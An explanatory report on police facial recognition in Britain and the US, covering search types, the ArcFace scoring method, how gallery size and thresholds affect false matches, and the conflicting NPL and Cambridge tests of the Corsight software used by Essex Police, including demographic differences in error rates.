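# Facial recognition in policing and intelligence: accuracy, demographic error and reproducibility

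## How police search for a face

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. A phone uses it to check whether a face matches the one stored on it, a task called verification, or one-to-one matching. Police usually have a picture of a person they cannot name and search for that person in a collection of photographs that may run to millions. This is called identification, or one-to-many search. It is harder than verification because every photograph in the collection is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person in the picture.

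Automated face recognition is about fifty years old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* traces it to the doctoral thesis of Takeo Kanade, whose program located landmarks such as the corner of the mouth and compared their positions. Such systems had limited success. Machine learning brought most of the later improvement, especially from the mid-2010s, when developers began to train large neural networks on huge sets of photographs. Police were already searching for faces before then. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has done so since 2011, and British police added the function to their national database in 2013. Both have since changed their software.

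### Three kinds of search

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, describes three kinds of police search in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). A retrospective search starts after an event with a saved image, such as a frame from a shop's CCTV, a phone clip, doorbell footage or a social media picture. In a live search, a camera films people walking past and the software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of wanted or missing people that the force compiles for that deployment. In an operator-initiated search, an officer who has stopped somebody photographs them with a phone app and can run the search on the spot without arresting them.

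Every UK force can run retrospective searches, mostly on the Police National Database, a shared intelligence system. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its search software, the database holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people the police have detained, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, gives a lower figure of over 16.5 million facial records. Neither body explains the gap, and they may be counting different things. The search figures agree more closely. POST counts 252,798 searches in 2024. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face-comparison software, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, found 291,341 in the year to 31 March 2026. That is about 24,300 a month, close to the Home Office figure.

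Live search processes far more faces but produces far fewer names. Cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, according to POST. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force and the largest user, had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 and made 962 arrests from them. The system immediately deletes the data of passers-by who match nobody on the watchlist, and the force destroys the watchlist after each operation. These deletions protect privacy but leave little evidence of how the system performed that day.

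Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had used live search by March 2026, according to POST. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* omits two forces that the Home Office names and adds three others, including Cambridgeshire, which had borrowed Bedfordshire's vans. The two lists together name sixteen forces. More forces are likely to use live search, as the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans. The same document reports 173 arrests from a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London.

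Police still use operator-initiated search on a small scale. South Wales Police scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which cites the Guardian's report of force figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Gwent Police use the same method, and the Metropolitan Police are trying it. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* also reports a pilot on 125 officers' phones in Merseyside and plans in West Yorkshire.

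The United States has no such national count. In *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a briefing for Congress, Finklea, Harris and colleagues (2020) wrote that the frequency and extent of police use were unknown. They reported that the main federal collection, the FBI's Interstate Photo System, held over 38 million criminal photographs open to face searches, which is roughly twice the British total. Most of the system's users are state and local police. A separate FBI unit runs searches for the bureau's own investigations and can also query some state and other federal collections.

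About one in ten US police departments uses facial recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and how much they use it varies widely. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports about 26,000 searches by the NYPD. The department made 2,878 arrests from face searches in its first five years with the software, and it does not run live searches. Detroit's police ran nine searches in 2025, after three misidentifications and the lawsuits that followed. That was 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

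A few companies supply most of this technology. The German firm Cognitec makes the software that searches the Police National Database. NEC, of Japan, makes NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use for live search and South Wales officers also use on their phones. The French company Idemia and DataWorks Plus are the NYPD's two suppliers, and the Home Office intends to use an Idemia algorithm in a new national matching service for retrospective and operator-initiated searches. Corsight, from Israel, supplied the live system in Essex, which the force paused after a study of bias, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Unlike the others, the American company Clearview AI supplies its own photographs. It claims to have more than 70 billion face images scraped from the internet, so a department that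 uses it can search for people whom police have never photographed.

### From a shop camera to a lead

When a shop camera in New York records a thief nobody can name, the detective saves a frame from the video as the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that police submit for a search. Under the NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the detective sends it with a case number to a specially trained facial recognition investigator, whose role British documents call the "operator". The operator checks that the request falls under a permitted use and picks the best of the submitted images. They may crop or rotate the image and correct its brightness, but may not alter the face. If the image is too poor, the operator can reject it and ask for another.

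The software's face detector then finds the face in the probe, and a trained model turns it into a template, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with other templates. The software version is the exact detector and model in use. It matters because templates from different models generally can't be compared with each other.

The software compares the probe image with the gallery, the stored photographs. British documents call the gallery the reference database, or the watchlist in live use. The NYPD's gallery contains arrest and parole photographs, except those from arrests that a court has sealed, and the NYPD never adds probe images to it. The software makes a template for each gallery photograph before the search. If the police change to a new model, they have to recompute all of those templates, which engineers call re-enrolment. For the Police National Database, that would mean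 processing some 19 million images.

Next, the software compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score, which measures how alike the two templates are. Finklea and colleagues point out that on a scale from zero to one, a score of one is the highest similarity the system can assign, but it does not show that the two images depict the same person. Scores from different companies' products are not comparable. The score is also not a probability, even if a vendor labels it "confidence".

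The operator sees only the gallery images at the top of this ranking, which form the candidate list. Some systems return only images that score above a match threshold, which POST reports is set at 0.6 in some British live systems. Others return a fixed number of faces, however weak the resemblance. When Finklea and colleagues described the FBI's system, it returned between 2 and 50 people, with a default of 20, at least 19 of whom would be the wrong person.

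All twenty candidates may be wrong, because the thief may never have been arrested and so may not be in the gallery. A search is mated when the person in the probe is in the gallery and non-mated when he is not. The person running the search doesn't know which kind it is. Testers do, because they build their test sets from people they have already identified, so they can measure a separate rate for each kind. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. NIST, the US standards institute whose tests most agencies cite, instead reports the share that miss him, called the false negative identification rate. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one wrong person above the threshold.

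The difference explains why one of the few published British figures says less than it seems to. HMICFRS found that 74% of retrospective searches returned at least one possible match. Out of every 1,000 searches, it could be that 740 were mated, that the software found the right person each time, and that the other 260 correctly came back empty. It could also be that only 500 were mated and that 240 of the 500 non-mated searches returned strangers, an FPIR of 48%. Both cases give 74%. (The searches that returned nobody do suggest that a threshold is at work.)

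Under New York's written procedure, the operator compares each candidate with the probe by eye, checking the ears, hairline, shape of the nose, scars and tattoos. If one appears to match, the operator passes it to colleagues for peer review, the detective runs a background check, and a supervisor gives or withholds final approval. CaraComp reports that about a third of the department's searches went without the supervisor's check. In the shorter British procedure, a trained operator assesses the returned faces and passes a confirmed match to the investigating officer, who checks it again.

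The detective finally receives a "possible match report". According to the NYPD, it includes the probe image and a warning that the match alone does not justify an arrest. The department's description does not mention the other candidates, the scores or the software version. Unless the department keeps those elsewhere, an outsider could not check whether the result is reproducible, meaning that someone else would get the same result using the same probe, gallery, software version and settings.

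### A lead, not evidence

The Home Office's *Summary* calls search results "not evidential". Police can use them as intelligence to steer an inquiry, but must look for other evidence before they act. The NYPD calls a match an "investigative lead only". A match does not by itself give officers probable cause, the standard that US police must meet before they arrest someone or obtain a warrant. The FBI also forbids agencies that search its photographs from making an arrest based on the result alone.

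How well the rule against arresting someone on a match alone protects people depends on what other evidence police use. In one federal bank robbery case that Finklea and colleagues describe, a search returned a photograph of a possible suspect, and investigators then interviewed his associates, who recognised him in the bank's footage. Because they knew him, they were an independent check on the software. A witness who has never met the suspect and is shown only the software's top candidate is a much weaker check, yet an arrest based on that identification would still not rest on the match alone. Wrongful arrests have happened when police met the wording of the rule but not its purpose. Finklea and colleagues also note that, even under the rule, the human examiner's comparison, made from the software's list of candidates, might itself serve as evidence in court.

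Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that HMICFRS found some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition). McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes police in Florida treating candidates as probable cause. British police learn that rule from training and guidance, since Parliament has passed no law specific to the technology. In November 2026 the Home Office promised such a law, along with a regulator and a statutory code of practice.

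Police who treat a match as a lead rely on later checks to catch earlier errors, which can occur at every stage of a search. The probe image may be too poor to support any comparison; HMICFRS found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces. The model may confuse some people more readily than others, and researchers call a difference in its error rates between groups defined by race, sex or age a demographic differential. The gallery may lack the right person, or hold photographs that police should have deleted. Raising the match threshold returns fewer strangers but misses more of the people police are looking for. A reviewer may settle on the most convincing lookalike, and an investigator may look for evidence to support a name instead of testing it. Even a sound search may be impossible to check later, because the same still can produce a different list after a software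 update. British forces face such a change from 2027, when the Home Office plans to make a new retrospective algorithm available to them.

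## How similarity scores become matches

Which faces reach the detective depends on how the software calculates the similarity score and where the police have set the match threshold.

### From a face to a score

After detecting a face, the software crops it and turns it upright so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. In many research systems, the result is a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts those pixels into a template, commonly 512 numbers long. Together, these numbers are coordinates that give the template a direction in a 512-dimensional space, much as two coordinates give an arrow a direction on a sheet of paper. No single number represents a recognisable feature such as the width of the nose.

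The network learns which direction to assign by practising on photographs with names attached. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, described one widely used way to do this. One of their training sets held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person has a "centre", a direction that represents them, and the network has to place every photograph nearer to its own person's centre than to any of the others. A formula called the loss measures how badly it has done, and training consists of changing the network's internal numbers, a little at a time, to make the loss smaller. For one photograph the loss is

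$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where θ_y is the angle between the photograph's template and the centre of the person it really shows, and the θ_j are the angles to everybody else's centres. The scale s, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, makes small differences in angle count for more. The margin m does the interesting work. It adds 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle to the right person.

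Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from the correct person's centre and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the loss is practically zero because the photograph is already closer to the correct person, so the network barely adjusts. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 69, which makes the wrong person count as nearer and raises the loss to almost 9. The network therefore keeps pulling photographs of one person together and pushing different people apart. In the ArcFace training run, the angle to the correct centre fell from around 90 degrees to around 30.

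After training, engineers discard the centres and keep the part of the network that produces templates. Police can search for people who were never in the training photographs because the network has learned a general way of arranging faces and can place new faces in the same arrangement.

To compare two faces, the software usually takes the cosine of the angle between their templates, which is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A score of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Some vendors use their own scale, such as 0 to 100, and outsiders generally can't see how they calculate the scores. Even NIST's testers receive the algorithms as compiled software that they can run but not read, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021).

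### Scores and probabilities

Converting an angle of 26 degrees into a probability, such as 90%, that two photographs show the same person requires two more pieces of information. The first is how often the software gives such a score to two photographs of the same person, compared with photographs of strangers. The second is how likely it was, before the search, that this was the right person.

Forensic scientists express how strongly a score supports a match as a likelihood ratio. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) explains that a ratio of 1,000 should mean the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show one person than if they show two. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, converts scores to ratios by calibration, which involves running the software on many pairs of images whose identities the laboratory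 already knows, then fitting a curve that converts any score into a ratio. A score of 0.9 might convert to a ratio of 50 with one product and 50,000 with another, or with the same product on better images.

The second piece of information is how likely the person was to be the thief before the search, which doesn't depend on the software. Suppose that any of 100,000 people in a city could be the thief and that the detective has no other evidence. Before the search, the odds that any one of them is the thief are about 1 to 100,000. A ratio of 1,000 raises the odds to about 1 to 100, so there is still about a 99% chance that the person the software picked is not the thief. If the thief must be one of ten people with a key to the stockroom, the same ratio gives odds of about 110 to 1 that the software has found the right person.

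When police search a large gallery, the odds that any given person in it is the one they are looking for are usually low before the faces are compared. Even with perfect calibration, as many as one stranger in 1,000 can have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more. In a gallery of 19 million, that could be 19,000 people.

One limit of calibration, according to *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), is that a ratio built from a score loses the distinction between similarity and typicality. Two photographs may look alike because both show an unusual face or because both show a common type of face. The unusual face is much stronger evidence because hardly anyone else could have produced it, but both pairs may get the same score and therefore the same ratio.

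A curve fitted to a mixed population can also be wrong for particular groups. Geradts ran eight systems on images of 4,991 synthetic people and fitted one curve for everybody. Compared with the average group, ratios were about twice as high as they should have been for Indonesian faces and about two and a half times too low for Northern European faces. In two collections of real photographs, ratios were overstated for Indian faces and understated for white ones, though the gap was small in the collection with cleaner images. Between 7% and 9% of the synthetic look-alike pairs got a ratio above 100, although they were different people.

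### The size of the gallery

Most police searches use a threshold or a fixed list length instead of a calibrated ratio. With a threshold, a larger gallery tends to produce more false matches because each search compares the image with more faces.

Let f be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. A single comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, all N comparisons stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that at least one stranger gets through is whatever remains:

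$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-f)^N$$

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula for software that searches by making N separate comparisons. Suppose one in ten million comparisons between photographs of different people passes the threshold. With a gallery of 180,000 photographs, the FPIR is about 1.8%. With the same software and threshold but a gallery of 19 million, roughly the size of the Police National Database, the FPIR is about 85%, and the average search returns 1.9 false matches.

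As long as the FPIR is small, it is close to N × f, so a gallery ten times larger gives about ten times as many false positives. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British government laboratory, tested the Corsight software that Essex Police use, and its results fit. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the FPIR was 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 and 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. Both figures imply a false match rate of about one in 100 million. (The fit is so exact that NPL may have calculated one figure from the other.)

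The formula also shows that a very low one-to-one error rate can still produce frequent false matches in a large search. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, reports an outside laboratory's test of its face-matching service, Rekognition. With the threshold at 95, the software correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs of different people in every demographic group, which means at most about 1.2 errors per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of a million photographs would have a 70% chance of returning a stranger. Grother and colleagues calculated that keeping the FPIR to 0.25% in a gallery of 12 million requires a false match rate of about one in five billion.

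Real galleries don't fit the assumption in these calculations that every comparison is independent and has the same chance of error, partly because they contain relatives. Grother and colleagues attribute the highest scores between supposedly different people to twins, siblings, look-alikes and people listed in the database under two identities. For people listed twice, the software is right and the records are wrong. For identical twins, a false match may be more likely than not, and police can't exclude such matches by raising the threshold without also losing many genuine ones.

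Probes also differ in how often they match strangers. Suppose that nine probes in ten never pass the threshold with a stranger, while the tenth has a very common type of face and a one-in-a-million chance of passing with each photograph. The average false match rate is still one in ten million. In a gallery of 19 million, though, only 10% of searches return a stranger, rather than the 85% the formula predicts, and each of those searches returns about 19 strangers. The formula gives the right total number of false candidates here but greatly overestimates how many searches return one. In the gallery of 180,000 the difference is slight, 1.6% against a predicted 1.8%.

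The false match rate also varies with the age, sex and origin of both people in a comparison. NIST's fuller version of the formula multiplies the false match rate between the probe's group and each gallery group by the number of people in that gallery group, then adds up the results. An innocent person's risk of a false match therefore depends partly on whom the police have photographed before.

NIST found that a significant minority of search algorithms do more than make N separate comparisons, and that some of these adjust the scores to hold the FPIR steady as the gallery grows. Geradts tested one public adjustment method, which compares each probe with a fixed set of 600 other faces and rescales the probe's scores based on its 100 highest scores against that set. If a product uses the gallery instead of a fixed set, the score for the same two photographs can change after the police add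 or delete other people's pictures.

### A few wanted people in a large crowd

Live search uses a small gallery but runs a search for every passer-by. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. With a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 1 in 5,000, the system correctly alerts officers to 18 of the 20. It also raises false alerts for about 20 of the other 99,980 people. More than half of the 38 alerts are therefore wrong, even though the system correctly raised no alert for 99.98% of the people who were not on the watchlist.

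If 200 of the passers-by had been on the watchlist, the same system would have produced 180 true alerts and 20 false ones. With only two, it would have produced one or two true alerts and about 20 false ones. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the number of people in the crowd who are on the watchlist differs.

OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from an American forensic standards body, acknowledges that false alerts may outnumber correct ones even for a high-performing system. It argues that testers should measure rates instead of counting alerts, because a count leaves out everyone the system correctly ignored. Rates are good for comparing two products, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are correct, which a laboratory cannot calculate without knowing how many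 wanted people will walk past.

Real deployments can do much better than the example. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), an Essex Police document, reports that the force's cameras had scanned 2.59 million faces by February 2026 and produced 350 positive alerts and four false ones, or about one false alert per 650,000 faces. Small watchlists may explain part of the difference. OSAC also warns that nobody knows for certain who is who on a real street, so the count of false alerts depends on what operators and officers conclude at the time.

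### Searches without a threshold

A high threshold makes a search more likely to miss the right person. Grother and colleagues measured this effect by searching 12 million mugshots. The best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches for people in the database. When the thresholds were set so that just one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned anyone, even the two most accurate algorithms missed the right person in 3% to 5% of searches for people who were in it. Because of this trade-off, British police leaders raised the threshold on their national database and then lowered it.

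Investigators can avoid most of those misses by dropping the threshold and taking a fixed number of the highest-scoring faces, such as the FBI's default of 20. Such a search always returns candidates, even when the person searched for isn't in the database, so its FPIR is 100%.

As the gallery grows, a top-ranked stranger is also easier to mistake for the person in the probe. The most similar stranger in a gallery of 200 will usually look only vaguely like that person, but the most similar in a gallery of 19 million will typically have a score that only about one in 19 million comparisons between different people reaches, and may well convince a human reviewer.

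*About-Face*, by the US watchdog group POGO, describes such a system in Washington County, Oregon, where the sheriff's office used Rekognition to return the five closest faces, however low their scores. Amazon had helped design this arrangement while publicly recommending a high threshold, and defended it by saying that people investigated every lead. This defence has some merit. Grother and colleagues found thousands of searches in which the right person ranked first but scored too low for an ordinary threshold, and a detective who wants leads would rather see that face than an empty list. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer can reject all five faces when all five are wrong.

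### A threshold belongs to one product

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 on a test of Amazon's Rekognition. The group built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress, leaving the threshold at its default of 80% (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The software falsely matched 28 of the 535 members with people police had arrested.

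Solving the gallery formula for the false match rate gives about one in 470,000 for that test. Two strangers very rarely reached a score of 80, so "80% confidence" did not mean that one in five matches between two photographs would be wrong. But each member of Congress was compared with 25,000 photographs of strangers, and about one search in nineteen returned a false match.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photos of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that the company guided police towards 95% or more, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Amazon almost immediately raised its recommendation for police work to at least 99%, in Wood's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Wood, a senior manager at AWS, had repeated the test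 at 99% with a gallery of 850,000 faces and found no misidentifications, GeekWire reported. The ACLU responded that Amazon's own website showed an 80% threshold for verifying users by their faces.

Amazon was right that the threshold mattered. If the formula held, an 80% threshold with 850,000 faces would have falsely matched about 450 of the 535 members, so raising it to 99% made a large difference. But Amazon's zero errors in 535 searches are still compatible with an FPIR as high as about 1 in 180, and the photographs were official portraits, not frames from shop cameras. Neither test could measure how many wanted people a 99% threshold would miss, because that requires mated searches.

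Amazon has since barred police from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations. AWS now tells its other customers to collect pairs of images like their own, label each pair as a match or non-match, and try different thresholds until the results are acceptable. OSAC gives police similar advice and treats the vendor's default threshold as only a starting point.

Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported that an earlier version of Essex Police's impact assessment promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", because false positives were equitable across demographic groups at that level. The figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's (2023) test of NEC's NeoFace for the Metropolitan Police, but Essex was using Corsight's software. The two companies' scores are not comparable, so the NEC test could not show how Corsight's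 software would behave at that setting for any group. The force told the magazine that its supplier had a contractual duty to ensure sufficient testing, but did not explain why it had relied on a test of different software.

The same assessment gave a false match rate of 0.0006, attributed to the supplier. NIST confirmed to Computer Weekly that this kind of figure describes one-to-one comparison. At that rate per comparison, a watchlist of 1,000 people would produce a false alert for about 45% of passers-by. Essex's false alert rate was far lower, so the figure can't describe the setting its vans were using.

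In the February 2026 version, Jennings writes that any threshold is specific to the software, and that the force's has been 55, on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100, in every deployment. If so, the force never used the borrowed threshold of 0.6 that its earlier assessment relied on. The police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against setting the threshold above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, and against setting it below 50 without an exceptional need. Lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, which Taylor thought was not necessarily worth it.

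Taylor was interpreting NPL's test of the software Essex uses. Cambridge researchers had also tested that software. Their results and recommendations differed from NPL's, according to committee notes published by ecda, the county's data partnership.

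## What accuracy tests measure, and why they disagree

Biometric Update reported that the Corsight software Essex Police use, set to a threshold of 55, had a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% in NPL's test and 50.7% in the University of Cambridge's. Depending on which test is closer to street conditions, the software would miss about one in nine or about half of the wanted people who walk past the force's vans.

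Both figures can be right because accuracy depends on the photographs, cameras, weather and people in the test as well as the software, and the two teams tested under different conditions. Testers can run software on stored photographs of people they have already identified, recruit people to walk past a camera, or count what happened in real police operations. Real operations provide the most realistic test, but testers know the least about who was actually there.

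### Stored photographs

NIST's one-to-many evaluation, which produced the results of Grother and colleagues, is the best-known test on stored photographs. NIST runs both mated and non-mated searches on photographs that it does not release, so nobody can train a model on them.

Because scores from different products are not comparable, NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that the same share of non-mated searches, such as 0.3%, returns a stranger. It then measures how many mated searches miss the right person at that threshold. This makes the ranking fair, but the thresholds are specific to NIST's photographs. A police force that used the same threshold with its own gallery and cameras would get a different FPIR.

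The University of Reading's research blog reports that the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard all missed fewer than 1% of the people they should have found when false positives were limited to 0.3%. In the 2021 results, the two most accurate algorithms missed 3% to 5%. The software has probably improved, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement because the 2021 test allowed false positives in only 0.1% of searches, and a stricter limit leads to more misses.

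Most problems in a live search arise before the software compares any faces. In a mugshot, the person stands still and faces the camera in even light, but a passer-by may be looking down, half hidden behind someone else, or too far away. The leaderboard also ranks the best algorithms developers have submitted, which may not include the product or version a force has bought.

Essex Police relied on laboratory results when they chose their software. According to Jennings, the supplier, Corsight, provided two sets of American results from 2022. In a Department of Homeland Security test, its algorithm identified 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin-tone group. The other set came from NIST's one-to-one comparisons. Jennings gives false match rates of 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women, and calls the gap the smallest of any algorithm submitted. That gap is 0.0006,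 which the force's earlier assessment had presented as a false match rate. However, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited, or its claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm.

### NPL's street footage

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) combines controlled testing with real street conditions. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Among the members of the public walking past were 401 people whom the organisers had recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, who supplied the under-18s. Each recruit was supposed to walk past the cameras ten times, and together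 they made 3,988 passes. Staff scanned a barcode on the recruit's badge each time, so NPL knew who had passed and when.

The organisers photographed each participant on the same day, in the style of a good custody photograph, with even light and a plain grey background. NPL put these pictures on a watchlist along with about 180,000 "filler" images, real Metropolitan Police custody photographs of about 116,000 people. The filler contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and of men and women. To measure the TPIR, NPL ran the video against the whole watchlist. To measure the FPIR, it took the participants' photographs off the list and ran the video again, so any alert on a participant had to be false.

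NPL originally used this footage to test NEC's NeoFace, and later replayed it through Corsight's Apollo 4. Stored video has a large advantage over a live test, such as a day on Oxford Street, which can't be repeated. NPL can run later software on exactly the same faces and know that any change in the result comes from the software or its settings.

The software recognised participants on 89.3% of passes at a threshold of 55. The rate was 93.8% at 45 and 83.1% at 63, a smaller change than one might expect.

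The false positive figures depend on far fewer events. NPL counted seven false alerts in the 3,988 passes, about 1 in 570, using the full watchlist of 180,000 images. Police use much smaller lists, so NPL divided that rate by ten to get 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000, and by a hundred to get 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800, without testing either size. Those two figures closely fit the gallery formula because of this arithmetic, so the fit does not support the formula.

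All seven false alerts came from three people. NPL gives the rate as 0.17%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) almost as large, at 0.13 percentage points. A rate two standard errors higher would be 0.43%, or about 1 in 2,300 for a watchlist of 18,000. That is still below the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested by the College of Policing, which writes guidance for British forces. So NPL's evidence that false alerts are rare is fairly good, at least for clear watchlist photographs, but three people are too few to support a figure as precise as 1 in 5,700.

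### Half the actors missed in Chelmsford

The Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey tested the live system as the force was using it. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Jennings describes the study as a broad replication of NPL's test of the NEC software, designed to reproduce the conditions of a real deployment. Yet the system missed about half of the people it should have recognised.

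Chance can't explain the gap between the Cambridge and NPL figures. Even if each actor counted only once, the margin of error would be about seven points on the Cambridge figure, and it is about two on NPL's. The threshold can't explain the gap either, because the software still recognised 83% of NPL's participants at a threshold of 63, well above the Chelmsford setting. Nor can the size of the watchlist, because NPL's was very large and a longer list can only make it harder for the right person to come first. The mix of people doesn't explain it, since white men, the group with NPL's lowest result, still had a TPIR of 86%.

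So either the software gave the right people much lower scores in Chelmsford, or it often failed to find their faces. That suggests the images differed. All five days of NPL's test were bright and sunny, yet the TPIR still ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. In Essex in February, the light is weaker and people wear hoods and scarves. NPL's organisers had also asked participants not to look down at a phone while walking towards the camera, whereas the Cambridge team set out to study the effect of partly covered faces.

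The watchlist photographs may matter as much. NPL's participants had theirs taken that day, whereas police often have to use whatever picture they hold. A false alert in Essex in August 2025 scored 75.46, while no false alert in NPL's test scored above 61. According to Jennings, the watchlist picture in the Essex case was a side view of a missing child, a kind of image that NPL's design excluded.

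The gap may also arise because NPL processed recordings, while a van has to process faces as people pass. The software may have differed too, since Jennings names Corsight as the product in the Cambridge test but gives no version number. Replaying the Chelmsford video with good same-day photographs on the watchlist would separate some of these causes. If the TPIR rose to nearly 90%, the cause would be the watchlist photographs, and if it stayed near 50%, the cause would be the street images or the software.

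The county's data ethics committee similarly advised Essex Police to talk to both teams together and try to explain the difference, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force's published response, *Live Facial Recognition*, instead concludes that both studies showed software that "performs at a high level". That description is generous, since the system missed half of the people it was meant to find.

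Essex Police's own evidence is closer to the Cambridge result. After its first false alert, in Southend in October 2024, the force replayed that day's footage against the same watchlist at a threshold of 40, instead of the 55 used on the day. The live system had correctly alerted on four people. The replay found those four and four more who, on visual comparison, appeared to be on the watchlist, so the live system had apparently missed half of the eight. NPL's figures (95.4% at 40 and 89.3% at 55) imply about one miss in sixteen. The replay covers only one day and eight people, and Jennings says that the visual comparison was not conclusive. But missed people are rarely measured in real deployments, and even this replay leaves out anyone the software also missed at 40.

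### Two verdicts on bias

Both teams found that the software recognised Black participants more often than white ones, and Black men most often. According to Jennings, the Cambridge gap was about ten percentage points. The researchers called it statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. NPL found a TPIR of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men but said the variation was not significant. Much of the public argument has treated the two conclusions as contradictory.

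The disagreement is smaller than it looks. NPL compared six groups together, defined by sex and ethnicity, and calculated that if the software treated them all alike, chance would still produce differences this large about 15% of the time. That is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it does not show that the groups have equal rates. NPL's figures for Black men and white men alone are about three standard errors apart, which chance rarely produces, although picking out the two extremes after seeing the results overstates the evidence for a difference.

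The same advantage in scores produces a smaller gap in TPIR when a system recognises nearly everybody. At a TPIR of 50%, many people score close to the threshold, so slightly higher scores carry a lot of them over it. At 89%, few people are that close. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage that produces a gap of ten percentage points in Chelmsford would produce a gap of only four or five in NPL's test. NPL measured a gap between Black and white participants of three points, give or take four, so the two tests are compatible on this question.

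Both measurements have weaknesses. More of NPL's Black participants attended on 28 July, the day with the highest TPIR, so conditions that day explain part of NPL's gap. The Cambridge result must depend on repeated passes by the same people, because a ten-point gap would not have been significant if 188 people had walked past once each. Ten passes by one person provide less information than one pass by each of ten people, and an analysis that ignored this would overstate its confidence.

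False alerts matter more to people who are not on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants, and that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. Jennings, however, summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications.

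At a threshold of 55, NPL had too few errors to settle the matter. The three people with false alerts were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. At lower thresholds there were enough errors to compare groups:

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 45 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% | 5.02% | 0% |
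| 40 | 3.27% | 6.98% | 0.30% | 10.24% | 0.24% |

These are the false positive rates NPL measured with the watchlist of 180,000 images. The variation between ethnic groups was statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. The software works the same way at 55, so the difference probably persists there, but there are too few false alerts to detect it.

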